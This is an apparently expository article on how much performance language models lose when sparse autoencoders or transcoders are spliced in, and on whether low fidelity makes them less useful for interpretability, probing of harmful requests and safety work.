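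Part of that improvement may come from using more latents. By the seventh layer, a residualized reconstruction can use the active latents of all seven SAEs, up to 1,120, while an ordinary SAE has 160. On Pythia-1.4B, ordinary SAEs did better with very few active latents, and the residualized ones overtook them only at 160 and above.

Poduval and colleagues also ran a version in which each SAE received the activation from an unmodified run of the model. The residualized SAEs then added only 0.026 to 0.058 nats on Gemma-2-9B, less than a tenth of what they added when errors could accumulate. This is a mild test, though, because each reconstruction overwrites the residual stream, so the output depends mainly on the last one.

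### Replacement models and error terms

Researchers at Anthropic took a different approach, which replaces MLP layers and leaves the attention layers in place. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but have a different target. An SAE reconstructs its own input, whereas a transcoder reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of the MLP at that layer and at every later one:

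$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\right) \qquad\qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $\mathbf{a}^{\ell}$ holds the strengths of that layer's latents, and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output. Training minimises the squared error of these predictions, summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. Ameisen and colleagues substitute $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ for every MLP output and call the result a replacement model.

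The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents. The replacement model kept the original attention layers, and its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. To leave out trivial tokens, the team kept only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, which contains many tokens that are easy to predict. The 50% figure can't be converted into a compute score without the replacement model's loss.

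Because errors compound from layer to layer, Ameisen and colleagues do not use this model to explain individual answers. They build a "local" replacement model for each prompt. At every layer and token position, they add the difference between the true MLP output and the predicted one as a constant:

$$\mathbf{y}^{\ell} = \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} + \underbrace{\left(\mathbf{y}^{\ell}-\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}\right)}_{\text{error term}}$$

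They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation scaling factors at their values for that prompt. With the error terms in place, every later layer receives the same input as in the original model, so the final output is exactly the same. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes the same distinction between a full replacement model and a local one that preserves the original MLP outputs.

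That agreement is no evidence that the transcoder is accurate, because the error terms guarantee it. A transcoder that always output zero would pass the same test, since the error terms would supply the entire output. It matters more how much of the explanation runs through error terms, which have no inputs in the resulting graph and no interpretation. Ameisen and colleagues measure this in two ways. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from something other than error terms. The replacement score is stricter, and counts only influence that can be traced all the way from the prompt to the output. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", where the next word is "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37.

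Reconstruction is much worse on some prompts. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term. The graph contained latents related to refusal, but there was no way to trace what had activated them. Ameisen and colleagues point out that poor reconstruction is unsurprising here because the prompt was unlike typical text. Unusual prompts are also among those that safety researchers most want to understand.

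Error terms also do not ensure that the local model responds to *changes* as the original does. When the team altered an activation in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes one way this could happen. In a toy model with a known circuit, a cross-layer transcoder matched the outputs but incorrectly represented a computation with several successive steps as a sum of single steps. Common sparsity penalties encouraged this.

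Earlier work on circuits of SAE latents also used error terms. Chen and colleagues say these terms make the circuits less interpretable, and they adapted the model in the hope of avoiding them.

### Benchmark accuracy

Few benchmark results have been published for models with an SAE spliced in. EleutherAI suggested that benchmarks would be a better test of the spliced model than loss, but left this for future work. The most useful results come from Chen and colleagues, who tested three Gemma 2 models, each with one SAE, on MMLU and on HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text. The standard errors are at most 0.4 points on MMLU and 0.5 on HellaSwag.

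| Model | Test | Original | With SAE | With SAE, model adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | MMLU | 49.3% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| | HellaSwag | 55.0% | 50.9% | 52.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | MMLU | 70.0% | 64.2% | 65.7% |
| | HellaSwag | 61.2% | 58.3% | 59.6% |
| Gemma-2-27B | MMLU | 72.1% | 70.9% | 71.3% |
| | HellaSwag | 65.3% | 61.0% | 62.7% |

Accuracy on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.6 points. The standard errors are about 1.6 points, so these drops are weak evidence on their own.

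Random guessing would score 25% on MMLU. Of the performance above that level, the SAE preserved 79% for the 2B model, 87% for the 9B model and 97% for the 27B model. These results give no sign that larger models lose more performance, though the HellaSwag results don't show the same steady improvement with size.

These scores also allow a rough compute comparison based on tasks instead of loss. Google trained Gemma-2-2B with about 7% of the compute it used for Gemma-2-9B. The spliced 9B model beats the original 2B model by 15 points on MMLU and 3 on HellaSwag. If accuracy rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute between the two original models, the spliced model's MMLU score matches that of a model trained with roughly half of the 9B model's compute, and its HellaSwag score matches that of a model trained with roughly 30% (author's arithmetic). Both figures are well above the 16% calculated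 earlier from the loss with another SAE for the same model.

The comparison uses two models, both trained by distillation, and accuracy may not follow a straight line between them. The result is also less favourable for the 27B model. With its SAE, it does about as well on HellaSwag as the original 9B model, which was trained with about a fifth of the compute. Still, the comparison suggests that loss-based scores can overstate how much SAEs harm performance on tasks of this kind.

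A language model that also accepts images gives a much worse result. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on one such model, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, using captioned images. Loss recovered was fairly competitive with that of SAEs for text-only models. But when they spliced an SAE in at every token, accuracy on three visual question-answering benchmarks dropped to near chance, and the model didn't answer coherently. They attribute this to the difference between captions and the benchmarks' more complex multiple-choice questions. The SAEs were also extremely sparse, with an average of five active latents, so it's unclear how far the result applies to less sparse ones.

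Splicing in the SAEs only at the image tokens lowered accuracy only slightly. Rajaram and colleagues take this as evidence that the SAEs capture visual features well. However, four of their five SAEs were at layer 12 or later. They also found that zeroing every image token after layer 12 barely affected the coherence of the model's descriptions. By then, the model seems to have moved most of what it needs into the text tokens, so an SAE could reconstruct the image tokens poorly in those layers without lowering accuracy much.

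### Longer texts than the SAE was trained on

The 2024 experiment on GPT-2 small also tested the SAEs on text longer than their training passages. They were trained on passages of 128 tokens, while GPT-2 can read 1,024. Squared error, the number of active latents and the added loss were normal up to about the 128th token, then rose sharply. The early layers, roughly 1 to 4, were affected most, while later ones continued to work somewhat past the training length.

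Testing only on short passages can give the wrong idea of which layers an SAE harms least. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a short passage. The unmodified model got 26.6% of 1,000 examples right. SAEs in early layers barely reduced its accuracy, while those in late layers reduced it appreciably. In the Children's Book Test, the model predicts a missing word after 20 sentences of context, which is often longer than 128 tokens. The unmodified model got 41.9% right. Accuracy fell to about zero with an SAE in an early layer, but the model kept about two thirds of its accuracy with one in a later layer.

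GPT-2 represents position by adding a different vector to each token's embedding. An SAE trained on 128-token sequences gets no training on the vectors for later positions, which probably explains most of the failure at the first layer. This is a weaker explanation for deeper layers, where activations are about ten times as large and the position vector is a small part of them.

The problem is less severe in some newer SAEs, such as Llama Scope's, which did only slightly worse on documents much longer than those used in training. This may be partly because Llama handles position inside its attention layers and doesn't add a position vector to the residual stream.

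### What an average can hide

On LAMBADA, the researchers grouped the examples by whether the original model, the spliced model, both or neither answered correctly. The change in average loss over the prompt had roughly the same distribution in every group, including the one where only the original model was right. That change was therefore a poor predictor of whether the spliced model would still answer correctly.

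There is a general reason to expect this, though it is mostly an argument, as the evidence for SAEs is thin. Most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict, such as the second half of a word or the end of a stock phrase. Suppose an ability matters on one token in a thousand, and an SAE cuts the probability of the correct token there from 90% to 1%. The loss on those tokens rises by 4.5 nats, but the average loss over all tokens rises by only 0.0045 nats. Nobody would notice this increase in the score, since it is about a twentieth of what Delisle and Tan's SAE adds to the loss of Llama-3.1-8B. Such failures are plausible because SAEs tend to leave out rare features.

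Performance could drop more on tasks with many steps. If a solution takes 200 tokens and the splice has an independent 1% chance of introducing a fatal mistake at each token, only about 13% of solutions will avoid one. This estimate is pessimistic because models can sometimes correct their mistakes.

An experiment with a different kind of approximation supports the idea that a few tokens matter most. *Sirius* (2024) tests models that skip part of their computation to run faster. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the reduced version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct usually followed the same approach as the full model until its first mistake. When the full model checked each token and replaced the unlikely ones, about 10% of the total, performance recovered fully. SAE errors may be distributed differently, and none of the SAE experiments above include GSM8K or a similar test.

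The MMLU results are evidence against the strongest form of this argument. Many of the questions depend on facts that rarely come up, yet the 27B model lost only 1.2 points. But each question only requires choosing one of four answers, so small errors have little chance to accumulate as they could in a long answer.

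## Does a low score mean that sparse autoencoders are of little use?

A low score alone does not mean that an SAE is of little use. It is a good reason to doubt that the SAE has captured everything a model represents at one layer, but much weaker evidence about whether the latents can help someone find a bug, form a hypothesis or steer the model. However, SAEs have often done no better than simpler methods on practical tasks, and reconstruction error explains only part of that.

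### Two readings of a low score

Bushnaq posted his estimate partly because he thought many people outside interpretability didn't realise how much performance SAEs lose. He pointed out that an SAE might capture only half, or even a tenth, of a model's features and still raise the loss by a small fraction of a nat. On this view, a method that loses the benefit of most of the training compute has explained little of what makes the model good.

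One person who replied to his post accepted the large drop in effective compute but guessed that SAEs could still be useful, and wanted researchers to judge them by how much they help with practical tasks.

Bushnaq's point and the reply could both be right, because the first is about how complete the reconstruction is and the second is about what people can do with it. They conflict only when a task depends on the part that the SAE leaves out.

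### Why a tenth of the compute is not a tenth of the model

A spliced model that scores 10% has the same loss as a compute-optimal model trained with a tenth of the compute. Under the refit scaling law, that compute-optimal model has 31% as many parameters and trains on 33% as much text (author's arithmetic). The same loss can therefore be reported as 10%, 31% or 33%, and there is no reason to treat any of these as the share of the original model that the SAE explains.

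The number of missing features could be almost anything. Take a model with 20,000 features and two SAEs:

- SAE A lacks one common feature, which matters on a tenth of all tokens and lowers the loss there by 1 nat.
- SAE B lacks 10,000 rare features. Each matters on one token in 100,000 and also lowers the loss there by 1 nat.

If these effects simply add up, both SAEs raise the average loss by 0.1 nats and get the same score, even though A represents every feature but one and B represents only half of them. Real SAEs tend to leave out rare features, so they are probably more like B, which supports Bushnaq's concern.

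The score can also understate how well an SAE captures features. An SAE might have a latent for every feature but get their strengths slightly wrong. For a compute-optimal model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP, an added loss of only 0.07 nats lowers the score to 10%, and many small errors could add up to that.

With an SAE spliced in, Gemma-2-9B kept 87% of its above-chance performance on MMLU, far more than expected from its loss. Splicing leaves most of the model in place, so even a score of 100% would not explain how the earlier layers compute the activation or how the later layers use it.

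### Why a high score would not be enough

A perfect score is easy to get with a dictionary that explains nothing. Bushnaq's example was the network's own standard basis, which treats each coordinate of the activation as a separate direction. If $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the direction of coordinate $i$, then

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(x_i,0)\,\mathbf{e}_i + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(-x_i,0)\,(-\mathbf{e}_i).$$

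An autoencoder can reconstruct an activation with $n$ coordinates exactly by using $2n$ latents, one for the positive values of each coordinate and one for the negative values, since latent strengths cannot be negative. Splicing it in therefore adds no loss. For Llama-3.1-8B, it would have 8,192 latents, with about 4,096 active on each token, compared with about 50 in Llama Scope. But these latents would only restate the original activation, so they would not help a researcher understand it.

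Worse reconstructions can be more informative. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, tested whether a classifier could detect properties such as a text's language or sentiment from only a few latents. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a classifier that used the model's own coordinates instead of latents scored 0.65. All the SAEs did significantly better, even though they only approximate the activation, which the coordinates specify exactly.

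Requiring sparsity rules out the standard basis, but it doesn't solve the problem, as the infinitely wide SAE described earlier shows.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, show a less extreme version of this with artificial activations. They generated 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of them in each activation. They then trained four kinds of SAE with the correct number of latents and correct L0. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four explained about 71% of the variance. But the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all of them common.

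Dictionaries that give equally good reconstructions can therefore differ about fivefold in how many true features they contain. The features in this experiment occurred independently, which is unrealistic, and fitting 3,200 of them into 100 dimensions makes the task hard. The experiment still shows that a dictionary can give sparse, accurate reconstructions without containing the right features.

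### How well do partly random SAEs do?

If fidelity is not enough, one could judge SAEs by how interpretable or useful their latents are. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual measures of this can tell a trained SAE from a partly random one. They built three kinds of partly random SAE:

- In one, the decoder directions are random and never change. Only the encoder learns.
- In another, the decoder directions can move slightly, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
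- In the third, the encoder weights are random and never change. The decoder and the activation thresholds learn.

The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch. The SAEs were trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B for 500 million tokens, and had 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160. The probing test measures how accurately a single latent identifies a concept, and random guessing scores 0.5. The editing test measures whether changing some latents can alter one fact without altering others, such as making the model say that Paris is in Japan but that its inhabitants still speak French.

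| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder close to random | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The SAE with a nearly random decoder also came within 0.03 of the trained SAE's score of 0.90 on an automated interpretability test. In that test, a language model describes a latent from examples and then uses the description to predict where the latent is active.

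Across three layers in two models, trained SAEs were significantly better than Korznikov and colleagues' baselines in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. Their claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is therefore a little too strong.

The SAE with the nearly random decoder can also learn a good deal about the model's features. A required cosine similarity of 0.8 lets each decoder direction turn up to 37 degrees from its random start. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction usually has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any given feature, but turning it 37 degrees towards the feature raises that to about 0.6 (author's arithmetic). But when Korznikov and colleagues raised the required similarity to 0.95, which limits the turn to 18 degrees, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64.

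These results weaken the case for relying on interpretability or probing scores when an SAE has a low compute score. If a partly random SAE scores almost as well as a trained one, a good score is weak evidence that training found the model's own features. Variance explained separated the trained SAEs from the random ones most reliably, with a significant difference in all 30 comparisons. Good fidelity doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features, but poor fidelity is still informative.

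Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general. They recommend testing each new design against the same random baselines.

### Do gains in fidelity bring other gains?

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues designed SAEBench to compare fidelity with other qualities. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven types on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, each with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. They measured loss recovered, interpretability, concept detection and how well the SAEs separated different concepts.

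The Matryoshka SAE is the clearest case in which these measures give different rankings. Its latents form nested groups, and training requires the smaller groups to reconstruct the activation on their own. This encourages the first latents to stay general instead of splitting into narrow ones. On Gemma-2-2B, at L0 values between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures but had lower loss recovered than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs.

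One of those five measures was feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has a latent for words that start with S and another for the word "snake". It can use one fewer active latent by letting the "snake" latent also represent the first letter. The S latent then stays inactive on "snake", and a researcher who relies on it to find words starting with S will miss some without knowing why. Absorption makes an SAE's latents less reliable but does not necessarily worsen its reconstructions, so a fidelity score may not reveal it.

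Increasing the number of latents from 4,000 to 65,000 generally improved loss recovered and automated interpretability. But absorption increased for every design, only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, and most of the other designs also got worse at removing a spurious correlation from a classifier. A higher L0 reduced absorption and improved fidelity and the results of some tests of concept separation, while a lower L0 often made latents easier for people to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise.

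Fidelity was still somewhat related to the other measures. Ordinary ReLU SAEs scored worst on loss recovered, and other designs also beat them on most of the other measures. The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs in removing spurious correlations did not appear on Pythia-160M, possibly because such a small model represents the tested concepts less well.

The SAEs compared in SAEBench all lose a noticeable amount of performance, and nobody has a nearly perfect one to test, so the benchmark also can't show how useful a nearly perfect sparse reconstruction would be. Small gains in fidelity within the tested range don't reliably predict usefulness, but a much larger gain might still make SAEs more useful.

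### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of SAEs on a practical task, detecting whether a user's request was harmful, including when the user had added a jailbreak (text designed to get past a model's safety training). They reasoned that if SAEs were a major advance, the technique should already make something possible that was difficult without it.

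The standard method for such a task is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on all the dimensions of an activation. Smith and colleagues expected it to do well on prompts like those it was trained on. But they hoped a classifier using only a few SAE latents would do better on new kinds of prompts, because it would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

They used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and 4,046 training prompts. A separate set of 3,850 prompts came from different datasets and contained jailbreaks absent from the training data. It also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous instruction.

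The linear probe was almost perfect even on the new kinds of prompt. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was about 0.999. Classifiers that used a single latent did much worse and couldn't even fit the training data. Those that used about 20 latents fit it but did clearly worse than the probe on the new kinds of prompt. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

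Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's whole reconstruction, which tests directly whether reconstruction error matters for this task. The table shows how much worse these probes did than probes on the original activation:

| SAE | Training prompts | Similar test prompts | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

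The reconstruction kept almost everything the probe needed on familiar prompts, but for the Gemma Scope SAE the loss was more than 20 times as large on new kinds of prompt. If these figures are differences in AUROC, the probe on the reconstruction would rank about 5% of pairs wrongly, compared with about 0.1% for the original probe. The missing information therefore mattered, and a test on familiar prompts would hardly have revealed this.

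Reconstruction error doesn't fully explain the poor results, because the classifiers with one or a few latents did badly even on data where the reconstruction kept nearly all the relevant information. The SAE may have spread its representation of harmful intent over many latents, or the model may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts. Smith and colleagues considered both explanations and thought several problems were probably involved.

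The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the test is weak evidence of whether SAEs decompose activations completely. He argued that even with a perfect SAE, a classifier restricted to a few latents might generalise no better than a linear probe. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the gap still counted against SAEs, because people want to detect harmful intent and the SAEs had failed to isolate it. Marks is probably right that the result doesn't test completeness, but the reply is a fair point about usefulness, since anyone who only needs a detector can train the linear probe.

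Other probing results are similar. Kantamneni and Engels (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probes in difficult conditions such as scarce data, unbalanced classes and wrong labels, and found that SAE probes did not consistently beat the alternatives. SAEs also seemed promising for finding spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, but simple methods could achieve similar results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the paper, the team says that good results for SAEs misled them several times and disappeared once they found a strong baseline. They also warn that reconstruction loss may not be a good proxy for performance on practical tasks.

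### Lower priority, then a new release

After these results, the DeepMind team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. Smith and colleagues said that their own test would not have been enough on its own to change the team's direction. Other groups' negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models also influenced them, as did how rarely SAEs had clearly beaten a strong baseline. They concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had probably invested too much in them.

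They still thought SAEs were worth keeping for debugging datasets. While preparing their data, they noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a classifier could have used punctuation as a shortcut. They corrected the data before training any of the probes, so the linear probe benefited too. They recommended that researchers spend much less effort on small gains in fidelity and more on understanding why SAEs fail at practical tasks.

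Nine months later, in December 2025, McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2. The reasons they gave are mostly consistent with the earlier decision, although the release looks like a reversal. Their technical paper cites a surge of research that uses SAEs to study how models work and to trace circuits, as well as the quality of outside research that the first Gemma Scope made possible. McDougall and colleagues were interested in large-scale circuit analysis and in debugging strange behaviour, but "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures".

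Google DeepMind also lists as an open question how much SAEs miss and how much this matters in practice. The release is evidence that the company considers SAEs worth supplying to other researchers, but not that their reconstructions had become nearly complete.

Some researchers think the wider reaction against SAEs has gone too far. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga calls abandoning them an overcorrection, but admits that they did not help with the writer's own interpretability research.

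### Which uses need a near-complete reconstruction?

The most demanding use of SAEs is showing that something is absent from a model. Marks thinks many people valued SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", the hope of making a model safe by listing everything it represents and checking the list for anything dangerous. This requires an exhaustive and accurate interpretation, so he thinks people who held this hope should be disappointed by SAEs.

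A short calculation shows why. Suppose there is a probability $p$ that a model has a dangerous feature, and a probability $c$ that the SAE would reveal the feature if it existed. If a search finds nothing, the remaining probability is

$$\frac{p\,(1-c)}{1-pc}.$$

With $p = 10\%$ and $c = 50\%$, an unsuccessful search lowers the probability only to 5.3%. With $c = 99\%$, the probability falls to 0.1% (author's arithmetic). The value of $c$ is unknown, and the compute score is not an estimate of it. But $c$ is probably low for features that rarely occur in the SAE's training text, and a feature involved in deception could easily be one of them.

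Finding a hypothesis is less demanding. If a latent suggests that a model relies on question marks, a researcher can change the punctuation and see whether the original model's answer changes. The experiment doesn't depend on the rest of the reconstruction. An incomplete SAE will miss some hypotheses, but that doesn't invalidate the ones that pass such a test.

Steering, which changes a model's behaviour by changing its activations, can avoid the reconstruction error entirely. Suppose a researcher increases the strength of latent $j$, whose direction is $\mathbf{d}_j$, by $\Delta$. The decoder is linear, so if the researcher also adds the original error back, the new activation is

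$$\underbrace{\hat{\mathbf{x}} + \Delta\,\mathbf{d}_j}_{\text{edited reconstruction}} + \underbrace{(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})}_{\text{original error}} = \mathbf{x} + \Delta\,\mathbf{d}_j.$$

The reconstruction cancels out, so even an SAE with a compute score near zero could supply a useful direction. This doesn't show that the direction would be better than one found by a simpler method.

Removing a concept is harder than adding one, because setting one latent to zero leaves in place any part of the concept that lies in other latents or in the error. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues say of their benchmark that changing a few important latents can be enough to alter behaviour, but removing a concept completely requires finding every latent that represents it. Circuit analysis has a similar problem, since the error terms that keep the model's output exact may also contain part of the explanation.

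Marks expects most of the value of interpretability to come from another use, correcting how a model reaches its answers when no available data separates good reasoning from bad. In one experiment, he and his colleagues took a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies but had also learned to rely on gender. They removed latents related to gender without needing examples labelled by gender. For this, the SAE has to capture enough of one known concept, not everything in the model. He argues that if interpretability is ever to be useful, even vague and approximate interpretability should already be useful.

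The evidence for this use is still limited. Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed. Another commenter doubted that the problem would often arise in practice, because a developer willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could instead collect better data.
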